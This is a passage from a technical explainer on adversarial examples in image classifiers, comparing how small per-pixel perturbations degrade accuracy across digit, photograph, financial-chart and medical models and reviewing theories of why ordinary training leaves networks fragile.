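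Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of pictures whose distance is larger than that budget, so the distances determine the whole curve. Suppose five pictures have distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 2 levels. Four of these are larger than 0.25 levels, so robust accuracy at that budget is 80%. Only one is larger than a full level, so robust accuracy there is 20%. The curve passes 50% at roughly the median distance, which is 0.4 levels in this example.

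Results are harder to compare between studies because they differ in how they treat pictures that the network gets wrong before any attack. Pintor and colleagues give these pictures a distance of zero when calculating a median, while Croce and Hein leave them out of their average distances. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, also leave them out when calculating the success rate of an untargeted attack. The choice affects results much more for a network that is 70% accurate than for one that is 99% accurate.

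The measured distance also depends on the attack, because a poor attack gives distances that are too large. *AttackBench* scores each attack by how close its curve comes to the best curve from all the tested attacks combined. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, two versions of the APGD attack that used different losses scored 97% and 39.1%.

### From 17 levels down to a tenth of one

Croce and Hein attacked naturally trained networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Restricted ImageNet. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet contains full-sized ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad animal classes. The table gives the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached at each budget.

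| Pictures | Accuracy as the budget grows (budget in intensity levels) |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.9% at 7.7; 74.6% at 12.8; 40.4% at 17.9; 12.8% at 23; 2.4% at 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6% at 1; 37.4% at 1.5; 21.2% at 2; 11.8% at 2.5; 5.4% at 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 74.6% at 0.25; 37.8% at 0.5; 12.2% at 0.75; 3.6% at 1; 1.0% at 1.25 |

The MNIST network classified 98.7% of clean pictures correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 89.2%. The average distance for successfully attacked pictures was 0.066 on MNIST, or about 17 intensity levels, and 0.006 on CIFAR-10, or about 1.5 levels.

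Only the Restricted ImageNet network loses nearly all its accuracy by one level, and it still classifies about three quarters of its photographs correctly at a quarter of a level. At that smaller budget, Ma's ResNet-18 classified almost nothing correctly when given technical indicators. Accuracy therefore fell closer to zero on gold charts than on these photographs, although the gold network was barely better than chance before the pixels were changed.

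Photographs from the full 1,000-class ImageNet set are easier to attack. Pintor and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and an older design, VGG16, on 1,000 of these photographs with a budget of 0.0004 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.1 levels. Their attack succeeded on 55.2% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 49.0% with VGG16. PGD succeeded on 51.0% and 49.0%, respectively.

Those success rates may overstate the attack's effect. The standard versions of these networks get nearly three in ten ImageNet photographs wrong without any attack. If the rates include those photographs, as the study's medians do, then the attack reversed only about a third of the right answers, which is still a large loss for a change of a tenth of a level.

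This is the closest comparison we have for the gold charts, because Ma also used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. This network design often fails at budgets below one intensity level even on photographs, which it was built for. Its failure on charts therefore needn't come from anything peculiar to charts, though charts or the gold-price task may have made it worse.

Much of the newer work tests defended networks, which makes it less useful here. For example, all 30 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested were robust models rather than naturally trained ones.

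### What differs besides the size of the picture

The budget needed to make about half of a network's answers wrong varies with picture size. The first three budgets below are interpolated from Croce and Hein's results, and the last comes from the ResNet-18 test by Pintor and colleagues.

| Pictures | Numbers the network receives | Classes | Budget for about half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 16 levels |
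| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 1.2 levels |
| Restricted ImageNet | 150,528 | 9 | 0.4 levels |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.1 levels |

Picture size doesn't closely predict how far the budget falls, although models of bigger pictures do fail at smaller budgets and there are theoretical reasons to expect size to have some effect. CIFAR-10 pictures have about four times as many numbers as MNIST pictures, and the budget falls by a factor of about 14. Restricted ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many numbers as CIFAR-10 pictures, but the budget falls only by a factor of about three. The pictures in the last two rows are the same size, and the budget still falls by a factor of four.

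The number of classes probably explains part of that last step. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, a photograph is more likely to lie close to some wrong answer than with nine broad groups. The photographs that ResNet-18 misclassifies even without an attack account for another part.

MNIST also has unusually high contrast. Its digits are nearly white strokes on a black background, so stroke and background differ by close to 255 levels, and a change of 10 levels is small by comparison. In a photograph, two kinds of fur may differ by only a few levels, and a classifier that has to tell them apart must respond to small differences.

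The networks also differ in design. Croce and Hein's MNIST network has four layers, their CIFAR-10 network has ten, and their Restricted ImageNet network is a ResNet-50. Two naturally trained networks can fail at very different distances even on the same pictures. Pintor and colleagues found a median distance of 0.134, or 34 levels, for the MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner had used, about twice the distance for Croce and Hein's. The first figure is a median and the second an average, and the attacks were different, but neither difference seems likely to account for a factor of two. A fair test of picture size would train one design on the same photographs and classes at several resolutions.

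### Candlestick pictures

The candlestick study introduced at the end of the previous section is the closest in subject to the gold-chart work, but it used a different kind of attack. The network in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* classifies patterns rather than predicting prices. It takes ten one-minute bars of the euro-dollar exchange rate and identifies which of eight traditional patterns they form, such as the "morning star", in which a falling market levels off and then turns upwards.

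The network receives the prices as a Gramian angular field, a matrix that records how each moment in a series relates to every other. The software first rescales the prices so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then turns each rescaled price x̃ into an angle, φ = arccos(x̃), and fills row *i*, column *j* of the matrix with

$$G_{ij} = \cos(\phi_i + \phi_j) .$$

On the diagonal, where *i* = *j*, this simplifies to 2x̃ᵢ² − 1. The ten diagonal entries therefore determine the ten rescaled prices, which in turn determine the other 90 entries.

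The researchers used this property to make perturbed examples for training. They multiplied each diagonal entry by a random number between 0.99 and 1.01, recovered the prices and built a new matrix. They repeated this up to three times before returning to the original, so the changes could accumulate. They kept only the examples that the network still classified correctly, because a change that altered the network's answer might also have destroyed the pattern.

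They then attacked the best network trained on clean data and the best one trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed data. The attack succeeded on 70.88% of examples with the first network and 62.64% with the second. The effect varied by pattern, with the success rate falling from 47.67% to 26.13% for one and rising slightly, from 93.87% to 94.67%, for another. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, with averages of 90.72% and 90.85% over 100 training runs.

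These percentages can't be compared directly with the results at a quarter of a level. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same absolute change to every entry, whereas multiplying by 1.01 changes each entry in proportion to its size. A change on the diagonal can also cause larger changes in other entries when the software rebuilds the matrix. Suppose a price near the top of the range has a diagonal entry of 0.98. Multiplying that entry by 1.01 raises it by about 0.01, but the entry that links this price to the lowest one moves from −0.100 to −0.071, almost three times as far. If the range from −1 to 1 were spread over 256 intensity levels, the first change would be about 1.2 levels and the second about 3.6.

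The perturbations were also random, so they do much less damage than calculated changes of the same size, like those in Ma's attack. A successful attack on a candlestick pattern also isn't always a mistake by the network. The patterns have strict rules, and a small price change can turn a white bar black, which may also change the correct label. The study gives some evidence that training on perturbed data makes a financial model more stable, but it doesn't show how that model would behave under a sub-level attack.

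### Medical images

Medical images are a better comparison, because researchers have attacked them pixel by pixel. The best-known study is *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, who are unconnected with the gold-chart paper. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up images of skin. Strong attacks such as PGD succeeded on these images with changes of less than one intensity level.

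The study concluded that medical models can be more fragile than models of everyday photographs, and offered two reasons. Medical images are full of fine biological texture, which gives the network many regions where a small change has a large effect. The networks are also very large for the task, because they were designed to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object and a medical task may have only two answers. According to the study, this excess capacity lets the loss rise steeply around each image.

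Networks trained on everyday photographs also fail at or below one level, so failure at these budgets doesn't by itself show that medical models are more fragile. Croce and Hein's network for animal photographs fell to 3.6% accuracy at one level, and the ImageNet networks failed on about half of their photographs at a tenth of a level. However, a two-class medical model has only one wrong answer for the attacker to aim for, which should make the attack harder. Settling the question would require comparing networks of the same design, trained on medical images and on everyday photographs of the same size, with the same number of classes and similar clean accuracy.

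The second explanation fits the gold results, where the large pretrained ResNet-18 collapsed and the small network did not, though the two networks differ in more than size.

The medical study also found that the altered images were easy to detect from the network's internal features, even though no person could see the changes. Simple detectors that used these features scored over 98% on AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. This score does not guarantee protection, because an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too.

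### What would count against the general claim

There is now little doubt that a naturally trained image model *can* fail below one level, and finding a sturdier model would not refute this. But ordinary training does not always leave a model with no accuracy at such budgets. Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 network kept 55.6% accuracy at a full level. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, the iterative attack in their comparison needed about two levels on average to reach the easiest wrong label. The MNIST networks are sturdier still, and Ma's small gold network kept most of its right answers.

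The CIFAR-10 figure of 55.6% is an upper bound, like every accuracy measured under attack, but it is probably close to the true value. PGD with 100 random restarts gave 55.6%, and Croce and Hein's own attack, which works quite differently, gave 55.7%. An older attack, DeepFool, reduced accuracy only to 62.6%. The close agreement between the two stronger attacks makes a much lower true value less likely, though still possible.

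It is harder to dismiss the intermediate claim that naturally trained networks for full-sized photographs lose most of their accuracy when each pixel can change by up to one level. One such network that kept, say, 60% accuracy at 1/255 under several strong attacks would be good evidence against it. Weak attacks can easily make a network look more robust than it is. On Restricted ImageNet at one level, for example, an attack called DAA left 39.4% accuracy even with ten restarts, while PGD left 3.8%.

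Gradients that round to zero can produce an even more extreme apparent exception. One CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training appeared to keep 90.2% accuracy under PGD at 8 levels. When Croce and Hein divided its outputs by a million, which changes none of its answers, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%. Their minimum-norm attack, which doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, reduced it to 0.3% without the division.

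A proof would be more convincing than any number of failed attacks. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, exact methods can calculate the smallest harmful change, but they take far too long on the large networks used for photographs.

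## How can changes too small to see add up to a wrong answer?

Changing one pixel by a quarter of an intensity level does almost nothing to a network's output. But an attacker changes tens of thousands of pixels, choosing the direction of each change so that all the tiny effects push the output the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation when they introduced FGSM. Researchers call it the linear explanation because it treats the network as a linear function for changes this small.

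### Adding up 65,536 small effects

A truly linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ therefore changes its output by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. As with FGSM, the worst case moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

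Over a short enough distance, a deep network's gradient acts like the per-pixel weights of a linear model. If gᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as pixel *i* brightens, and each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst change in the output is about ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. With *n* pixels and an average absolute gradient of *m*, this is ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the matching rule for other norms. For example, if the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited to ε, the worst change is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

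If each of the 65,536 pixels in a gold chart can change by up to ε = 0.25/255, the changes can add up to 64.3, where 1 is the difference between black and white in a single pixel. An average absolute gradient of 0.0156 per pixel is therefore enough to shift the output by 1. Changing one pixel with that gradient from black to white would shift the output by only 0.0156, assuming the network stayed linear over the whole range.

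To change a two-class network's answer, an attack has to bring the gap between its scores for "rise" and "fall" down to zero. That gap equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the network's confidence in its answer.

| Confidence in the answer | Gap | Average absolute gradient needed at 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.022 |
| 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.072 |

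The late-fusion ResNet-18 in the gold-chart study had an average confidence of 0.80, yet an attack that changed only its indicator picture, by at most a quarter of an intensity level per pixel, reversed nearly all its correct answers. If the linear explanation is right, the gradients on that picture must average roughly 0.02 on a typical day. Anyone with the network could check this by measuring them.

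### Random noise mostly cancels out

Suppose every pixel moves by the same quarter of a level, but a coin toss decides whether each one goes up or down. About half the contributions raise the output and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of ε*m*√*n*. For a gold chart, √*n* is 256, so if carefully chosen changes would shift the output by 1, random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 0.004.

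The factor of 256 assumes that all the gradients are the same size. If only 1% of the pixels affected the output, and all equally, the factor would be about 26. The gold-chart study did not test random noise, but the estimate still helps predict its effect. The quarter-level attack reversed only a handful of the small network's answers on price charts. Noise with a small fraction of that effect would probably have reversed hardly any, so the network's MCC probably halved because of the attack's choice of directions.

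In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) used the same reasoning to predict how far a picture must move to reach a network's decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. If that surface is flat, the distance in a random direction is about √*d* times the shortest distance, where *d* is the number of input values. They proved that this still holds approximately if the boundary curves only slightly. They also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation only from combinations of *m* randomly drawn directions. The required distance is then √(*d*/*m*) times the shortest one, so if *m* is 1% of *d*, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long.

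They tested the second rule on four combinations of network and image set, from MNIST digits to ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pictures for each. Even when the attacker could change the picture in only a hundredth of the directions, the measured distances were on average just 4% to 10% above the prediction. This close match is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat in most directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including noise with a limit on each pixel.

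Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random perturbations with chosen ones. For each picture they attacked successfully, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, each no longer than a set multiple of the successful attack's Euclidean length. The table gives the share of these pictures that the network misclassified under at least one of the random perturbations.

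| Pictures | Input values | Noise up to 2× the attack | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The ImageNet networks were far more resistant to noise than the two-class networks, as the cancellation argument predicts for larger pictures. This was true even though they choose among 1,000 classes, which should make their answers easier to change.

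The flat-boundary model nevertheless makes noise look safer than it is. Sutton and colleagues proved that, if the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, a random perturbation of length up to δ crosses it with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2} .$$

For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times the attack's length, the bound is about one in ten million per try. With 2,000 tries, at most one picture in 5,000 should fail, but about two in five did. On ImageNet the bound is effectively zero, yet one or two pictures in a hundred failed. The attacks may have missed the shortest route to the boundary, which would make the noise a larger multiple of the true distance. Or noise this strong may carry a picture well beyond the region where the boundary is roughly flat.

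Cancellation also explains why training on noisy pictures is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random changes of up to 64 levels per pixel, then attacked them using FGSM with changes of the same maximum size. A network trained without noise got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. The error rate was 86.2% when the training noise moved each pixel up or down by the full amount, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount within the limit. Most of the noisy examples barely changed the network's output, so training had almost nothing to correct.

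### Do bigger pictures make it worse?

In the formula ε*mn*, doubling the number of pixels doubles the damage only if the average gradient stays the same. Suppose we enlarge a picture by replacing each pixel with four copies. A linear model can divide each weight by four and still give exactly the same output. The sum of its absolute weights stays the same, so the worst damage does too.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised a version of this objection. If the weights keep their size as the picture grows, the attack's effect on the output and the output itself grow by the same factor. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then at 200 by 200, which is about fifty times as many pixels. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits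 took a typical change of about 42 levels per pixel at the small size and 40 at the large one.

Neural networks behave differently, according to Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Their weights do shrink as the input grows, but not by enough. Before training begins, the software normally draws each weight at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. This keeps signals from swelling or dying out as they pass through the layers. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√*n*, and the worst damage is proportional to

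$$\varepsilon \times n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n} .$$

They proved that this holds for a wide class of networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of design. The proof assumes that the weights average to zero, that weights in different layers are independent, and that each unit passes on a signal about half the time. These assumptions fit an untrained network well but fail after training. The theorem also does not cover networks with residual connections (shortcuts between layers), such as ResNet-18.

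To study networks after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels. They trained networks with the same number of weights at each size and attacked them with a budget of about 0.2 levels. The sum of absolute gradients still grew in proportion to √*n*, or about eightfold from the smallest size to the largest. Vulnerability increased with picture size, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks. It faded when the researchers trained the networks strongly against attacks.

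These results are compatible with those of Tanay and Griffin. Their linear classifier was trained with a penalty on large squared weights, and that penalty is smallest when a weight is split equally among copies of a pixel. A neural network starts with a different random weight for each copy, and ordinary training evidently doesn't make these weights equal.

In the gold study's enlarged indicator pictures, the attack can change each of the roughly 291 pixels in a matrix cell separately. If the network's gradients have the same sign throughout a cell, this does no more damage than changing all the cell's pixels together. But if the signs vary at random within each cell, it does about 20 times as much. Attacking the original matrix before enlarging it would show which case is closer to the truth.

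The √*n* rule fits only some of the differences between the image sets compared earlier. It predicts that the budget needed to make about half the answers wrong should fall sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, which is between the falls measured with nine classes and with 1,000. It predicts only a twofold fall from MNIST to CIFAR-10, far less than the measured fall. Picture size could therefore explain much of the difference between small and large photographs, but little of the difference between digits and photographs.

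In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied the size of pictures while keeping their subject the same. They shrank large pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks on them. Attacks generally needed smaller changes at higher resolution. For a classifier built on CLIP, a widely used pretrained image model, the typical change per pixel that fooled it on 90% of seed pictures fell from about 0.34 intensity levels at the smallest size to 0.11 at the largest. CLIP first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so larger pictures gave the attacker more pixels to change while the pretrained model's own input stayed the same size.

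Some theorists have gone further and argued that the geometry of spaces with many dimensions makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Their proofs require the pictures in each class to be spread widely through the space of possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of that space real classes occupy and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their measurements, one well-known lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example becomes negative, so it guarantees nothing. The researchers leave open whether the effect of resolution comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

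### Is a network really linear over such short distances?

The strongest evidence against the linear explanation comes from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many image networks are piecewise linear: they follow one linear formula in each small region of the input space and switch to another at the border. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exactly where these switches occur on the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction did. The gradient also changed substantially, differing from its starting value by more than 250% on average along the line.

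This rules out a single linear formula for the whole path, but it weakens the adding-up argument less. The attack depends on the total of the gradients along its own direction. If the gradient changes by random amounts at different pixels, those changes mostly cancel in the total, just as random noise does. Sotoudeh and Thakur also used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which usually fail only under changes larger than one level, so the paths they studied were probably much longer than a quarter of a level.

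Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, up to 50. A linear model with ten classes has at most nine such directions, because a change at right angles to all nine doesn't alter the gap between the correct class and any wrong one. In the real networks they found all 50, and in the naturally trained ones the perturbations were still hard to notice. The boundary must therefore bend. They measured much more bending in the directions that attacks use than in random ones, which may be why the flat-boundary rule did so well in tests with random directions.

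At very small budgets, though, several results favour the linear explanation:

- Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences and attacked them at about 1.3 levels. Networks with the same average gradient size were almost equally vulnerable, whichever defence had produced them.
- Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, computed adversarial examples from a linear approximation of the network. Training on them worked as well as training on 40-step PGD examples for perturbations up to 1.2% of the picture's Euclidean length, and less well beyond that. A quarter-level change to every pixel of a medium-grey picture is about 0.2% of its length.
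- Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step is usually enough to reverse the answer of a convolutional network with random weights.

The last proof shows that an attack can succeed even if the network is only roughly linear near the picture. Suppose the output is at most *a*, the gradient has a length of at least *C*, and the gradient changes by no more than *C*/3 within a distance of 2*a*/*C* from the picture. Moving against the gradient for that distance lowers the output at a rate of at least 2*C*/3, for a total of at least 4*a*/3, which is enough to take it below zero. Daniely and Mehalel showed that all three conditions very probably hold for large inputs. The perturbation's length is the picture's own length divided by √*d*, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. For a medium-grey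 picture of 65,536 pixels, that would be about half a level per pixel, times the constant. The proof covers untrained networks, so it shows that fragility can exist before training but not how much remains afterwards. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the most common type.

Results from the gold networks provide another rough check. In a linear model, the effects of attacking two pictures add up. When Ma's small early-fusion network was attacked at one full level, the MCC fell by 0.193 for the price chart alone, 0.183 for the indicators alone, and 0.406 for both, close to the sum of 0.376. At a quarter of a level, the separate losses were 0.059 and 0.056, which sum to 0.115, and the joint loss was 0.103. MCC measures the output only indirectly, but these results are what a nearly linear network would produce, as is Ma's finding that random starting points made the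 attack no stronger.

### A linear model can also be very robust

Tanay and Griffin's other objection is that some linear models have no adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100-by-100-pixel pictures with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight all 5,000 pixels on the right about equally.

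The adding-up formula applies exactly to this classifier and shows why it is safe. Each weighted pixel adds to the gap between the classes as reliably as it adds to the attack's effect. To reach the boundary, the attack has to move every pixel on the right by half the brightness range, about 127 levels, which turns that half of the picture grey and leaves a person unable to tell the class either.

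The deciding quantity is therefore the ratio in Croce and Hein's distance formula, the gap divided by the sum of the absolute gradients. The ratio is 127 levels in the black-and-white example, and for ResNet-18 on gold indicators it is evidently below a quarter of a level on nearly every day that the network gets right. The linear explanation shows why chosen changes cause sudden failure and random ones have little effect, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves the gradients so large.

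## Why does ordinary training not remove the weakness?

Ordinary training leaves the gradients large because its objective attaches no cost to them. The adversarial objective differs from the natural one by a maximum inside the average:

$$\text{natural:}\;\; \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \qquad\quad \text{adversarial:}\;\; \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

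The natural loss depends only on a network's outputs on the training pictures. Suppose two networks both give the true label a probability of 0.9 on every training picture, so both have a natural loss of 0.11. If a quarter-level attack lowers that probability to 0.89 in one network and to 0.2 in the other, their adversarial losses are 0.12 and 1.61.

This explains only why ordinary training can end at a fragile network, not why it so often does when a more robust network might have an equally low loss. One possibility is that the fragile network is more accurate.

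### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small model in which this is true. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, one reliable feature and a set of weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a mean of ηy, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1.

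With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one feature matches the label 51.2% of the time, so a single feature is nearly useless. The average of all the features has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the mean of their average becomes −0.03y, and the average has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. Each shift is tiny compared with the feature's own random variation.

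Adding the reliable feature doesn't protect the classifier from the attack. The best possible classifier weighs evidence by its log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely it makes one label than the other. The reliable feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The weak features together typically contribute 2 × 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 18. After the attack, they contribute 18 toward the wrong label, which outweighs the reliable feature's 2.9.

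Tsipras and colleagues proved that natural training produces this weakness in a standard linear classifier. When the weak features have a mean of at least 0.04 in this example, minimising the natural loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss instead makes the classifier rely on the reliable feature, which gives 95% accuracy both with and without an attack.

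### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

In this model they must. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, and the attacker can move each feature by at least 2η, then Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier obeys

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error} .$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error can have at most 76%.

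The attack makes the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. In 95% of attacked +1 examples, the reliable feature is still +1. These examples look the same as unattacked −1 examples whose reliable feature is wrong, which make up 5% of −1 examples. A classifier that predicts +1 in both cases gets the attacked examples right and the unattacked ones wrong. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. More data wouldn't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier that uses the exact probabilities.

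The theorem assumes a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues reply that classifying real pictures is probably not such a task. They point out that people recognise objects despite tiny pixel changes, and they cite work by Yang and others showing that the classes in image sets are already well separated in pixel space. If so, a classifier could correctly label every picture and everything near it. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile patterns, and that a network might use those patterns even where a robust alternative exists.

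The accuracy theorem can't explain why networks fail on stored 8-bit pictures when pixels change by less than half an intensity level. Any classifier of these pictures can be made robust to such changes by first rounding every pixel to the nearest whole level. Rounding leaves stored pictures the same, so clean accuracy doesn't change. It also removes a quarter-level perturbation, for example, so robust accuracy at that budget equals clean accuracy. An equally accurate classifier that is perfectly robust to these small changes therefore exists, however hard the labels are to predict. The network itself is still as fragile as before, and an attacker can still use whole-level changes.

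Natural training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including thousands of faint ones, so networks may learn these faint patterns whether or not a robust classifier would need them.

### Do attacks use real patterns?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such faint patterns in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of ±1, a feature is useful if

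$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 ,$$

and robustly useful if it stays so under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images, but a small adversarial change can make it unhelpful. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a shift of 0.06 lowers each weak feature's score from 0.03 to −0.03 and the reliable feature's score from 0.90 to 0.84.

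To test whether real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, each new label was random. In the other, a fixed rule gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. The fixed rule makes the test stricter, because a network that learned to label dog shapes as cats would misclassify ordinary dogs.

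| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The perturbations must have contained something that helps a model recognise real cats, even though people see nothing meaningful in it.

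Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features, faintly present in the perturbations, could account for at least 23.5 points of the random version's 88% accuracy. This objection is much weaker for the fixed-rule version, in which the visible shapes point to the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They started from an adversarially trained network, which relies mostly on robust features, and rebuilt the training pictures so that only the features used by that network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 and found that changing the data helped a lot against small pixel changes but did not replace changing the training objective. Under pixel changes of up to three intensity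 levels, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy, against 3.7% for one trained on the original pictures. At up to eight levels it kept 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

Some non-robust features may be small pieces of the patterns that people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than statistical accidents. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks on perturbed pictures whose labels were assigned by a fixed rule, then tested them on pictures in which only robust features were useful. Accuracy on nine ImageNet classes was between 22% and 25%, about twice the chance level, which suggests that the networks had learned such pieces.

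### Perturbations with nothing in them

The relabelling experiment shows that some attacks use real features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that don't. He searched for perturbations that make one network give a chosen wrong answer while ten other networks, trained on the same task from different random starts, still give the right one. If a perturbation contained real evidence for "cat", the other networks should respond to it too.

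Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight levels, then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling and retraining: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelling and retraining: agreement with the wrong-label rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

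The new attack works just as well on its target, but a network trained on the resulting images learns nothing useful about the real classes. It learns to match the visible shapes with the wrong labels, so its accuracy is below chance.

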